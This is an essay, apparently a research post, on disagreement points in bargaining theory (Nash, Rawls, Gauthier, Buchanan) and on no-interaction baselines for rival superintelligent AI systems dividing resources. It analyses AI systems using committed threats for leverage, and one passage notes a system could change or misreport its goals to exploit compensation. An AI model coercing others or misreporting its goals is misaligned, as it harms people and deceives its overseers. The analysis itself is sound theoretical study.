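# No-interaction baselines as threat-free disagreement points in bargaining between AI rivals

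## Disagreement points and how threats move them

In bargaining theory, a disagreement point is the pair of payoffs, one for each party, against which the gains from a bargain are measured. In the simplest case, it is what the two would get if they failed to agree. A party can hold out for more if its own payoff in this pair, its fallback, is good or if its rival's is bad. Each side therefore has a reason to worsen the other's fallback, which it can do by threatening harm. A no-interaction baseline is a disagreement point that leaves out the effects of dealing with the other party, so threats cannot change it. The idea has its roots in political philosophy, and it also bears on the terms on which two powerful AI systems with different goals could settle their differences without a fight.

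Suppose one such system, A, wants as much computing as possible spent on mathematics, and another, B, wants as many living creatures as possible. Both need matter and energy. They could fight, which would destroy some of what both want, or they could agree on a value handshake, in which rival AI systems merge their objectives into one that both then pursue. The merged objective would give some weight to mathematics and some to living creatures, and A and B would have to bargain over these weights.

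### Utility and the Nash solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the standard account of such a bargain. It gives each party a utility for each outcome, a number chosen so that the party always prefers the gamble with the higher average. If A is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a coin toss between X and Z, then Y's utility is halfway between those of X and Z. A's preferences don't determine a unique utility function, because if u fits them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different degree sizes and zero points.

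Nash assigned zero utility to the outcome in which the two bargainers do not cooperate, so a utility of zero does not mean having nothing. This was a natural choice for traders, but Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that there is no canonical way to look at an agent and tell which outcome is its zero. The rest of the theory takes Nash's choice as given.

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the parties could reach together. Nash assumed that it is bounded and convex, because two parties can reach the points between two agreements by tossing a coin. He then set conditions for a reasonable solution. There must be no other feasible point that both parties prefer. If the set is symmetric between the parties, they must gain equally. If they would settle on a point in one set, they must also settle on it in any subset that contains it. The only rule that satisfies all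 of these conditions is to choose the point that maximises the product of the two gains, (x − dA)(y − dB), where x and y are the payoffs to A and B under the agreement and dA and dB are their fallbacks.

To prove this, we set both fallbacks to zero and rescale the two utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would then have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line where payoffs sum to 2. The solution for the square must be (1, 1), by symmetry and because no other point in the square is better for both. By the last condition, the solution stays the same when we shrink the square back to the real feasible set.

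Nash gave the example of Bill and Jack, who own nine small items between them and have no money. His rule picks the trade that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities in the paper, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but these gains can't be compared because the two scales are unrelated. Tripling all of Jack's utilities triples every product, so the rule still picks the same trade. Adding a constant to his utilities also changes nothing, because the constant cancels when his fallback is subtracted. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on the units, though it does depend heavily on the fallbacks.

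### Dividing a fixed total

The solution takes a simpler form when the parties can pass utility between them at a fixed rate, as two firms can pass money. Economists call this transferable utility. There is then a total V to divide, and if A gets x, B gets V − x. The product to maximise is (x − dA)(V − x − dB). Its two factors add up to V − dA − dB whatever x is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives A's share:

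x = (V + dA − dB) / 2

The cooperative surplus, V − dA − dB, is what an agreement yields beyond the disagreement point. Each party gets its fallback plus half of that surplus. For a given V, A's share depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, so A gains as much from lowering B's fallback by one unit as from raising its own by one.

In an invented example, suppose V is 100 and A and B would each get 0 if they did not interact. They split the total 50/50. Now A acquires a weapon that, if used, would reduce B's payoff by 60 and A's own payoff by 10. If A can convince B that it will use the weapon when talks fail, the fallbacks become (−10, −60). The surplus rises to 170, each party takes 85 of it, and A ends with 75 to B's 25. A gains 25 without using the weapon, even though the two can still produce only 100 together.

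In general, a threat to do damage h while losing c oneself shifts (h − c)/2 from the victim to the threatener, so the threatener gains whenever h is greater than c. The shift can leave the victim worse off than if the two had never met. If the weapon could do damage of 130 and A would still lose 10 by using it, B's share would be −10. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a similar case in dollars. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has but costs her $500. She demands $1,000, although under the formula she could get $4,750.

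The formula assumes that utility is linear in whatever changes hands. In a comment on Critch's post, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that this holds for the games that matter most, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the cosmos, because the stakes are too large. If utility isn't linear, the edge of the feasible set curves and the 75/25 figure no longer follows. The product rule still applies, however, and a lower fallback for B never moves the solution in B's favour.

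### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Nash's 1950 theory could not account for A's weapon because it assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. In the extended game, each party first commits to an action that it will carry out if they reach no agreement. The two then bargain, and the payoffs from that pair of actions serve as the disagreement point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) defines the threat point as one at which neither party could get a better bargain by committing to a different action.

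With transferable utility, A wants dA − dB as large as possible and B wants it as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, even though the bargain that follows benefits both. The result extends beyond Nash's solution. Kalai and Kalai report in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major solutions of this kind coincide when utility is transferable, and their own "CoCo value" builds on them.

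Suppose B acquires the same weapon on the same terms. A party that threatens alone gets 75. If both threaten, the fallbacks are (−70, −70) and the split returns to 50/50. Each does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten. They end up with the same division as before either was armed, but a breakdown in the talks would now leave each at −70 instead of 0.

The theory rewards harm in this way partly because of an axiom that, as Treutlein sets out, Nash added in 1953: taking options away from a party can never raise what the game is worth to it. Suppose A's only fallback action is to fire, and B is unarmed. The fallbacks are then (−10, −60), and the product rule gives A 75. If A regains the option of holding its fire, the axiom implies that it must still get at least 75. Anyone who wants to keep the axiom but stop rewarding the threat must therefore deny that the bargain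 should start from the harmful fallback, even when A has no other fallback.

A threat can leave its victim worse off than no bargain at all, even when the threat is not extreme. In a small game that Treutlein works through, the players get 3 each if they do not cooperate, but one of them can take an action that leaves itself with 2 and the other with −3. If that outcome is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75. Both would get 4 if the disagreement point were 3 each.

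All of this depends on A being willing to fire. Once the talks have failed, A would rather not, because firing would lower its payoff by 10. Treutlein counts this against the threat point as a model of human bargaining, since people often cannot commit to acting against their interest when the time comes. AI systems might be better at committing if they could bind themselves in ways a rival can inspect, though that is a guess about systems nobody has built. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend the solution to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

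Treutlein also suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not accept a committed threat as the disagreement point. The weapon would be useless if A were sure that B would never give in, but B's refusal has to be as believable as A's threat, and nothing in the set-up favours B. People usually have outside protection against threats. Critch observes that someone threatened in a business negotiation can go to the police, and that a fixed fallback makes sense only if each party has a protected place to walk away to. Two AI systems strong enough to contend for everything may have no higher authority to protect them.

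### Rawls on threat advantage

The political philosopher John Rawls rejected dividing gains by threat advantage, whether or not the threats were credible. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) wrote, "To each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." He argued that people accept principles of justice to avoid the appeal to force and cunning, so a ranking of competing claims has to rest on something other than a person's capacity to intimidate. Trial by combat fails this test, though he granted that it does rank claims, since some win and others lose.

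Rawls was criticizing an example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and the two must divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke would prefer silence. This gives Matthew the threat advantage, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls changed the example so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke plays violin sonatas. On the same analysis, it is fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

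Rawls's own starting point removes much more than threats. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which he lists wealth, political power and native endowment alongside threat advantage among the things that should not shape a fair agreement. A stronger AI system would have to give up every advantage, including productive ones. Rawls was also writing about principles for a society of people who want justice, and A and B may not want it. Any reason they have to keep threats out of their bargain is more likely to be the cost of the weapons and the risk that somebody will have to use them.

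### Telling a threat from an offer

Repairing the theory by forbidding threats would require a way to recognise them, and Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" shows why this is difficult. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) reports that Nozick held a proposal to be a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action considerably worse than they would have been in the normal or the morally required course of events. These two standards can classify the same proposal differently. Suppose a slave-owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a disagreeable job. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that there be no beatings and no slavery.

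Nozick let the recipient's preference decide whether to compare a proposal with the normal course of events or the morally required one. The slave would prefer the morally required course, so he faces a threat. An addict whose supplier suddenly demands an unpleasant task on top of the usual $20 also faces a threat, because he would prefer the normal course. Zimmerman resists the moral comparison because, if coercion depends on prior rights, a dispute about coercion is really a dispute about those rights. He points to a third comparison, with what the recipient could have done for himself had there been no proposal. That is all one needs to know to see that a highwayman is making a threat, regardless of how he has treated his victim before.

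A's proposal to B can likewise be either a threat or an offer. "Accept 25 and I will not fire" is a threat if B's fallback is 0, but it offers B a gain of 85 if B's fallback is −60. Treutlein points out that in bargaining generally, the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome one takes as the default. A rule against threats therefore cannot determine the disagreement point, because one needs the disagreement point to apply the rule.

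Nozick's two comparisons, with what morality requires and with the normal course of events, are also hard to apply to A and B. Systems with unrelated goals may share no morality, and a party can change the normal course of events in advance to its own advantage, as the slave-owner did. For example, A could start harming B well before the talks and then offer to stop. Zimmerman's kind of comparison with what would have happened otherwise looks more promising.

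### A test, and a proposal

We can test whether a disagreement point is threat-free without labeling proposals. Suppose one party gains a new means of harm that it would not use if there were no bargain to influence. If the split stays the same, the disagreement point is threat-free. Nash's threat point fails this test because A's weapon moves the split from 50/50 to 75/25. The breakdown baseline, which is what each party would actually get if talks failed, including the results of any fighting, passes only as long as nobody can commit to a threat. Once A has committed to firing, a breakdown would give the parties (−10, −60), so that becomes the baseline.

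The test covers only harm done for leverage. Rawls's drummer would drum even if there were no bargain, because he likes to, so a disagreement point can pass the test and still give him the full bargaining advantage of his noise.

The no-interaction proposal would set each party's fallback at what it could have got without the other's effect on it. It draws on Gauthier's version of the Lockean proviso, a rule against bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens another's. The proposal has two readings. Under the absence baseline, a party's fallback is its solo payoff, which is what it would get if the other did not exist. Under the non-interference baseline, the fallback is what each party would get if both existed but neither took from, damaged or obstructed the other. Other designs, such as the ROSE value, try to reduce the effect of threats by different means.

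A's weapon has no effect under either reading, so the fallbacks stay at (0, 0) and the split stays at 50/50. The readings differ in the drummer case. The absence baseline gives each man every evening, because Matthew could drum every evening if there were no Luke, and Luke could play his sonatas in peace if there were no Matthew. The non-interference baseline keeps both men within earshot, so someone has to decide whether drumming through a sonata counts as obstruction.

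## Gauthier's proviso as the starting point for a bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from a bargain among people who each pursue their own interests. Its seventh chapter sets out a proviso that forbids harming someone only when the person doing the harm benefits from the victim's presence. Rawls's drummer may therefore drum while his neighbour plays violin sonatas. The violinist would be better off without him, but the drummer gains nothing from having a violinist next door.

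*Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) quotes Gauthier's view that even fair procedures give an impartial outcome only if they begin from an impartial position. Gauthier therefore rejected the threat point as the starting point for a bargain. Someone who seizes the products of another person's labour and then proposes a deal may get her agreement, but has given her no reason to keep it. *Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post that shares its title with Gauthier's book, quotes him making this point from the victim's side: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

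### Three versions of the proviso

John Locke held that people own their bodies and their labour, and therefore come to own any unowned thing they mix their labour with, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Torek (1994) notes in *Liberties, Not Rights* that this condition, taken literally, rules out acquiring anything scarce.

Robert Nozick reworded the condition but kept its purpose. In his version, which Hubin and Lambeth (1988) quote in *Providing for Rights*, taking an unowned thing creates no permanent property right if it worsens "the position of others no longer at liberty to use the thing". Others may be left with less to use, as long as they are no worse off overall.

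Gauthier changed the condition in two ways. He applied it to everything people do to one another, because he wanted it to forbid freeloading and parasitism in general. He also added an exception for cases in which somebody has to lose and the only choice is who. His version forbids worsening the situation of others "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own ...". His shorter wording forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". He treated the two as equivalent, but Hubin and Lambeth point out that the longer one is misleading, because his own examples allow some unnecessary harms.

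The base point for worsening is the outcome that the other person would expect in one's absence. A worsens B's situation if B would have done better had A not been there. Hubin and Lambeth explain that bettering needs a different comparison, because it makes no sense to ask how well off A would be in A's own absence. A betters its situation through interaction with B if it prefers what it gets to what it would have got without B. An action breaks the shorter rule only if both conditions hold. A slave-owner normally meets both, since he would lack the slave's labour without the slave, and the slave would be free without him. (How long an absence to imagine is a further difficulty.)

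### Harming and withholding help

Gauthier's proviso forbids pushing a man into a pond, because that worsens his situation, but permits walking past a man who is already drowning. Walking past only fails to better his situation, since he would also have drowned if the walker had not existed. The proviso also permits the walker to charge for a rescue.

Being able to withhold help can give a party more leverage than a weapon. In the earlier invented example, A had a weapon and got 75 of the 100 that the two could produce. Suppose instead that A has no weapon, but a natural fault is about to do the same damage to B, 60, and only A can repair it, at no loss to itself. After the repair, they can still produce 100 together. Without any interaction, A would get 0 and B would get −60. With these fallbacks, A's share is (100 + 60)/2, or 80. A gets more than it did with the weapon because withholding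 the repair, unlike using the weapon, would not lower A's own payoff.

The split still counts as threat-free, since A could not improve it by acquiring a new means of harm. But A would profit from causing damage and passing it off as a natural fault, so the parties need a way to establish the cause. *Rational Self-Interest and Gauthier's Proviso* defends a theory in which people have natural rights to accommodation as well as to non-interference, because it would serve their self-interest better than the proviso alone. A right to accommodation might reduce A's 80. The parties would then have to settle how much help each owes the other, which is hard if their goals have nothing in common.

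### From the proviso to property

Gauthier used the proviso to work out what each person brings to the bargain, beginning with the person's own body and powers. A woman alone could use her own powers but nobody else's. If she keeps using them when other people are around, she is no better off than she would be without those people, so she can't be taking advantage of them. If someone else uses her powers, he gains something he would lack in her absence, and he interferes with her own use of them. Each person therefore has an exclusive right to his or her own powers.

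A similar argument covers the fruits of labour. A farmer who cultivates a plot for her own use would have done the same alone, so she does not better herself through interaction, even if somebody else wanted the plot. Anyone who then seizes her crop gains from her work and leaves her worse off. He may still take the crop if he pays her enough to leave her with no net loss, which Gauthier calls full compensation. This can be less than market compensation, which is what she could get for the crop if it were hers to sell.

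Once people intend to trade, each must also compensate the others for any losses his or her activities cause them. The last step is exclusive possession. Eve lives on an island that several families use in common, and she wants part of it for her own family. If she could count on keeping the land, she would farm it intensively, so she could live better on a small area and give up her claim to the rest. The other families could then live better on the remaining land and also trade with her. Gauthier concludes that she can take the land without worsening their situation, and that anyone who restored common use would worsen the situation of most people. From then on, nobody may take her crop and just compensate her for the loss. They must offer her an exchange that she accepts, and the growth of exchange allows people to specialise.

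A person therefore comes to the bargain with rights to his body, his powers and the fruits of his labour, and with the goods he has acquired initially or through exchange. These endowments are unequal, because Gauthier leaves differences in natural talent in place. Lehning finds it odd that a theory of morals by agreement begins with rights that nobody has agreed to, and suggests an earlier contract to settle them. But the parties to that contract would also need a disagreement point, so the same problem would arise again.

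Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument but denies that it supports such strong property rights. Suppose a farmer occupies good land, leaving poorer soil to a neighbour who would otherwise have farmed it. If the neighbour takes enough of her crop to make up the difference, he is no better off than he would be in her absence, so he owes her nothing. Eve does not get an exclusive right either. A man who takes her crop and fully compensates her does not worsen her situation. He may worsen the situation of others who benefited from her farming, but he gains nothing through interaction with them. If Torek is right, a party brings its own powers to the bargain but has a much weaker claim to its holdings.

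### The upstream fisherman

Gauthier's best-known test case involves people who fish along a river. One lives upstream and dumps his waste in the water, which kills many of the fish further down. The man downstream would be better off without him. But the polluter would dump the same waste if nobody lived below, so he gains nothing from his neighbour's presence. The proviso therefore allows the pollution. Hubin and Lambeth explain that Gauthier wanted to capture the idea of taking advantage of someone, which the polluter does not do.

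The verdict changes if the two men intend to trade. The polluter kills the fish downstream, which increases his neighbour's demand for the polluter's own catch. Torek reports that Gauthier then requires the polluter to pay full compensation, because he now betters his own situation by harming his neighbour.

Two AI systems could easily have the same relationship. Suppose A covers planets with machines that search for proofs, and B, which wants living creatures, counts every such planet as a loss. A would build the same machines if B did not exist, so it isn't trying to pressure B. To use invented figures, suppose each system would get 0 alone, they could produce 100 by agreement, and without an agreement A's machines would lower B's payoff by 40.

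If the bargain starts from what the proviso allows between parties who do not trade, the fallbacks are (0, −40), and A gets 70 to B's 30. If it starts from their solo payoffs, as under the absence baseline, the fallbacks are (0, 0) and each gets 50. If A must fully compensate B when they fail to agree, A gives up 40 to bring B back to 0, so the fallbacks are (−40, 0) and A gets 30 to B's 70. This assumes that A could not avoid the harm at a smaller loss by building fewer machines. The same activity, which A would have carried on anyway, can therefore raise A's share, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the starting point.

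Gauthier's theory does not clearly settle which of these is right. He presented the proviso as a limit on what people may do before they bargain, which suggests that the starting point includes any pollution the proviso allows. Yet Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, takes Gauthier's baseline to be what would have happened if the negotiators had never met. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, measures the gains in Gauthier's theory against what people might have produced without interacting. Both descriptions match the absence baseline. But A and B are about to make a deal, so the compensation rule for people who intend to trade fits their situation best. That rule is the least favourable of the three to A.

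If A fired the weapon in the earlier example, it would be worse off than if B did not exist. The shorter wording of the proviso would not forbid this, since A would not have bettered its situation. The longer wording would, because A doesn't need to fire to protect itself. Gauthier certainly meant to exclude such cases, since he also required the starting point to be free of coercion. The compensation rule gives a reason to exclude them, because A's readiness to fire raises its share of the bargain, just as the dead fish improve the polluter's position in trade.

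### Minimax relative concession

Once the starting point is fixed, Gauthier divides the gains by a rule that he calls minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other with at least its fallback payoff. Each then has to give up part of its claim. If A's maximum claim is mA, its fallback is dA and it ends up with x, its relative concession is:

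(mA − x) / (mA − dA)

A's relative concession is 0 if A gets everything it claimed and 1 if A gets only its fallback. The rule picks the agreement that makes the larger of the two relative concessions as small as possible. As with Nash's rule, the choice of units and zero points makes no difference, because they cancel in the fraction.

Suppose A and B have 100 units of energy to divide, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Each unit is worth 1 to either of them, but B cannot use more than 50. Nash's product rule gives each of them 50, so A gives up half of its maximum claim of 100, while B gives up none of its maximum claim of 50. Gauthier's rule gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3, so each concedes a third of its maximum claim. Any other division would raise one side's relative concession above a third.

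With two parties and a convex feasible set, the two relative concessions are always equal, and economists call the result the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) describes the same principle in terms of gains, as giving the parties the largest equal relative advantage. The parties may need a lottery to reach this solution. In one of Gauthier's cases, worked through in the blog post *Morals by Agreement Part 3* (2010), Jane goes to a party and Brian joins her with probability 7/16.

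The rule does not by itself stop threats from affecting the split, so Gauthier's protection against them has to come entirely from the starting point. With the fallbacks that A's weapon creates, (−10, −60), and a total of 100, A can claim up to 160 and B up to 110. Each claim is 170 above the claimant's fallback, so each side concedes 85, and A again gets 75 to B's 25.

Torek suspects that the argument for the division rule also depends on a threat. Gauthier reasons that a bargainer with a larger stake feels more pressure to agree. Part of that pressure is the fear that there will be no deal, and Torek thinks this may be the same threat that Gauthier criticises in the economist James Buchanan's work.

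### Buchanan's natural distribution

Buchanan's starting point includes whatever people would manage to take from each other. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people on an island with no law. Each can produce goods, defend his stores or raid the other's. Buchanan first supposes that they leave each other alone. One uses six units of effort to get ten units of bananas, and the other uses five to get twelve. This doesn't last, because each can gain by raiding. They settle into an equilibrium in which neither could do better by changing only his own behaviour. Buchanan calls this outcome the "natural distribution", a term he takes from the economist Winston Bush.

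Buchanan holds that the two have a basis for making contracts only at this point. Both spend effort on attack and defence that they could put into production, so both can gain from an agreement to disarm. The more successful raider enters that agreement from a stronger position. If the difference in strength is great enough, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weak agreeing to produce goods for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence. Buchanan calls it arbitrary to start from the position in which each person keeps what he produces.

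The natural distribution is a kind of breakdown baseline, since it is what the parties would get without a deal. It differs from Nash's threat point because the parties raid to get goods, not to gain leverage, so neither has to commit to an action it would rather not take. Viminitz also favours a breakdown baseline. He agrees with other contractarians that complying with a distribution that worsens one's condition is irrational, but he measures worsening against what would happen if the parties failed to agree.

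Gauthier objects that the weaker party would have no reason to keep Buchanan's agreement. In Torek's account, the stronger party could enforce its extra share only by threatening to return to the natural distribution, and Gauthier thought this threat was not credible because returning would benefit no one. Handing over the extra share would also encourage others to use predation and coercion before bargaining.

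But a return to raiding could benefit a party that is good at it, and Gauthier's objection is weakest against such a party. In another invented case, A would get 40 and B 60 if each kept what it produced, while raiding would leave them with 50 and 20. Starting from the outcome of raiding, A can bargain for 65, so B has to hand over 25 of its 60. If B stops handing this over, A has only 40 and would do better to start raiding again. If raiding would get A only 30, A would have no reason to go back to it, and Gauthier would be right. In *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan allows for the first possibility, noting that one party may do better in the natural distribution than by relying on its own production.

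Torek also doubts that the proviso leads to the peaceful division Gauthier wanted. He discusses a simple version of Buchanan's world in which goods fall from the sky onto two people. Gauthier would let each keep what lands on him. But if one of them had not existed, his portion would have fallen to the ground, and the other could have picked it up. A person who takes the other's portion is no better off than he would have been alone, so he does not break the proviso.

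### Harms it allows and acts it forbids

Hubin and Lambeth like the idea of starting from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, but they deny that Gauthier's proviso correctly identifies what counts as a violation.

The proviso lacks a proportionality requirement. If someone has to lose, a person may do any amount of harm to another to avoid a slight loss of his own. A could destroy something worth 60 to B to save something worth 1 to itself. Torek notes that Gauthier requires people to minimise the loss they impose in such situations, but this doesn't help B if A has no less harmful way to avoid its loss. Hubin and Lambeth would add a proportionality requirement, but that would mean comparing A's losses with B's on a common scale, which Nash's rule and Gauthier's division rule both avoid.

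The proviso also allows harms that somebody else would have done anyway. Hubin and Lambeth describe a cruel slave-owner whose slaves would belong to an even crueller man if the owner were not around. The slaves are better off than they would be without him, so by Gauthier's measure he does not worsen their situation. This problem would not arise between two AI systems that are alone in the world, but it could arise among three.

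In other cases the proviso seems to forbid too much. Suppose an injured man hires a bounty hunter to bring back the person who injured him. The bounty hunter earns more than the search costs, so he is better off than he would be if the fugitive did not exist. The fugitive is worse off, because nobody else would have found him. The bounty hunter therefore breaks the proviso, although Hubin and Lambeth think he does nothing wrong. A victim who punishes an attacker can also break it. The punishment may deter other attackers, leaving the victim safer than if the first attacker had never existed, while harming the attacker more than the attack benefited him.

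Gauthier could reply that the proviso belongs to ideal theory, which describes what justice requires when everyone complies with it. Nobody would then need to punish injuries or catch fugitives. Hubin and Lambeth assume that he intended this, which suits his need for a hypothetical starting point. But the proviso then gives no guidance about what to do after a violation. If B has damaged A, the two could still bargain as if the damage had never happened. The proviso would not settle whether A may retaliate while B refuses to negotiate.

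Ideal theory does not help with rivals who care about how they compare. Hubin and Lambeth imagine two farmers at opposite ends of a valley, Old McDonald, who is good at farming, and Young McDougal, who is not. Each would most like to outdo the other, would next prefer to be the only farmer in the valley, and would hate to come second. McDonald is therefore better off than he would be without McDougal, while McDougal is worse off than he would be without McDonald. McDonald breaks the proviso just by farming as well as he can. If he has to compensate McDougal before he can use his powers fully, envy gives McDougal bargaining power that Hubin and Lambeth consider unwarranted.

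Gauthier answers that he intended the proviso for people who take no interest in each other's interests. Hubin and Lambeth reply that anyone who wants to gain has reason to care about relative strength, because it affects what he can get. They add that people may have no reason to accept a bargain based on false assumptions about what they want. Gauthier also said that he trusted theory over moral intuition, but Hubin and Lambeth think their cases cast doubt on whether rational people would bind themselves to his principles.

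A and B do not fit Gauthier's assumption, because B cares about what A builds. The compensation rule therefore gives B a reason to object to more of what A builds. If A's machines reduce B's payoff by 60 instead of 40, A owes B 60 in compensation when they fail to agree, and B's share of the bargain rises from 70 to 80. A system that could change its own goals or misreport them might exploit this. The absence baseline removes this opportunity from the fallback, because B's solo payoff does not depend on how much it would have minded A's machines.

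## Specifying and computing what a party would get alone

To find A's solo payoff, we have to describe a world without B in enough detail to say what A could achieve there. As a formula, it is:

sA = max over π of E[uA | M−B, π]

Here uA is A's utility function, π is a plan A could carry out, M is a causal model of the world, and M−B is that model with B removed. A's solo payoff is the highest average utility that any single plan would give A in the world without B.

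The calculation needs four inputs. A's utility function ranks the outcomes. Its technology and starting resources, such as chips, energy and territory, determine which plans it could carry out. A causal model gives the probable results of each plan. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe the standard form, a list of variables with equations that set the value of each from the values of others. To see what would happen if a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and leave the other equations alone. To remove B this way, we have to decide which equations to replace and which values to use instead.

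### Planning without a rival

With B gone, A doesn't have to anticipate a rival's choices. It may have several best plans, but they all have the same value, so the solo payoff is a single number.

The breakdown baseline can have more than one value. In an invented example, A and B each hold land worth 50 to them. If both arm, A ends up with 40 and B with 15. If only one arms, it gets 45 and the other gets 5. Neither party gains by being the only one to arm or the only one to disarm, so a breakdown in talks could leave both armed or both unarmed. With 100 to divide, the unarmed fallbacks lead to a 50/50 split, while the armed ones give A 62.5. The solo payoffs are 50 each, because neither party would have anyone to arm against.

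In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor runs into this problem when trying to base fallbacks on equilibria, because there are usually many equilibria and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one. The non-interference baseline can raise the same problem. B still exists, so A's payoff depends on where B settles and how much unclaimed matter B uses first.

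### Four ways to remove a party

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing needless side effects face a similar choice, because they need to know what the world would be like without the system's influence. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes two versions of that world, one in which nobody ever turned the system on and one in which it runs but does nothing, for example by outputting an empty string. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that these researchers use the comparison to restrain the system, not to measure how well it performs.

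To calculate what party A would get alone, we can remove its rival B from the scenario in at least four ways. Suppose A's land is worth 40 to A, but would be worth 50 if B had not damaged it years ago. B's land is worth 30 to A with the factory B built there, and would be worth 10 without it. An unclaimed field is worth 20 to A.

| Meaning of "removed" | What A can use | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
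| B never existed | Undamaged land, the field, B's land without the factory | 80 |
| B vanishes now | Damaged land, the field, B's land with the factory | 90 |
| B is behind a wall | Damaged land and any of the field on A's side | 40 to 60 |
| B is present but inert | Damaged land, the field, and B's land and factory if A may take them | 60 or 90 |

If B had never existed, A would not have suffered the old damage or inherited the factory. If B vanishes now, A inherits the factory and the damage remains.

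In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found a related trade-off in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall that will break it, and the system earns a reward for taking the vase off. Suppose the designers penalise any difference from a world in which the system never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the system has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The designers can prevent this by comparing with a world in which the system skipped only its latest action. But then a system that puts a vase on the belt may escape the penalty, because by the time the vase breaks, it is on the belt in the comparison world too.

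Removing B only from the present onward likewise lets B escape responsibility for past harm. If B poisoned A's land last year and the crops will fail next year, A's solo payoff already includes the loss, so B gains in the bargain from the harm. Krakovna and colleagues address this by working out each action's later effects when the action is taken. A and B could do the same only if someone had been recording these effects since before the talks.

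The wall fits some of Gauthier's language. In Torek's summary, a person betters his situation if he does better than he would have done in the other's "absence or unavailability for interaction". Gauthier also imagined several Robinson Crusoes, each on a separate island, and Hubin and Lambeth quote him as holding that whatever each produced there could not be unjust. The sea separates the Crusoes, but two AI systems on one planet have no natural border, so somebody has to decide which side of the wall the field is on. That makes this reading closer to the non-interference baseline than to the absence baseline.

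B may harm A more by doing nothing than by acting. If B runs the cooling for A's computers and stops, they overheat. A's payoff could be far lower than if B had never existed, because A would have built its own cooling. The same happens if B vanishes now, so under either reading, a party can lower its rival's fallback by making itself hard to do without. The baseline could instead assume that the cooling keeps running. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) allows this kind of choice because it measures harm against a stated default action, which need not be inaction, much as a medical trial can compare a drug with another treatment instead of a placebo. The parties would still have to agree on the default.

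### How long an absence

Hubin and Lambeth raise a dilemma about how long an absence Gauthier wants us to imagine. If we imagine that the other person never existed, a father could abuse his daughter terribly without worsening her situation, because she would not exist without him. But if we imagine the other person absent only for the moment, the proviso forbids too much. Suppose two people who have often helped each other compete for an object. The loser would have got it if the winner had been away that day, and the winner may be better off than if she had been alone, because beating a rival improves her reputation. She would then break the proviso, because the help they gave each other in the past is not counted.

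AI systems can depend on each other's existence too. Suppose B's developer trained it largely on A's outputs, and the two systems can now produce 100 together. If either vanished today, the other would get 40, so they split the total 50/50. But if A had never existed, B's developer might have built only a weak system that could get 5. A's share then rises to (100 + 40 − 5)/2, or 67.5. If the developer would have found other training data and built a system that could get 30, A's share is 55. The division therefore depends on what B's developer would have done without A.

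B might not have existed at all, in which case the formula has no plans to compare. B's utility function could still assign a value to a world without either system, since that world would contain some living creatures. But this value would measure how well the world suits B's goal without B, not what B could contribute. If B cared only about its own operation, even this value would be hard to interpret.

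Other shared origins create similar difficulties. Suppose A and B run on chips from the same factory. If B vanished today, A could use B's chips and would have more computing power. But if B had never existed, the factory might have had too few orders to open. A baseline built from many short absences of B, one after another, would credit A with B's chips but never count the possible loss of the factory. Similarly, if A had never existed, B's investors might have given B the money that went to A, or they might have spent less because they had no rival to beat. We therefore can't tell whether A's existence has raised or lowered B's solo payoff. Examining the two systems would not help, because the answer depends on the investors.

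Each party can influence the other through training data. If A's developer collected text from the internet after B had begun publishing there, removing B from the start would change what A learned, which might change A's skills, its view of the world and possibly its goals. The formula uses A's present utility function, so the parties would have to combine A's present goals with the abilities of a system that might not have had those goals.

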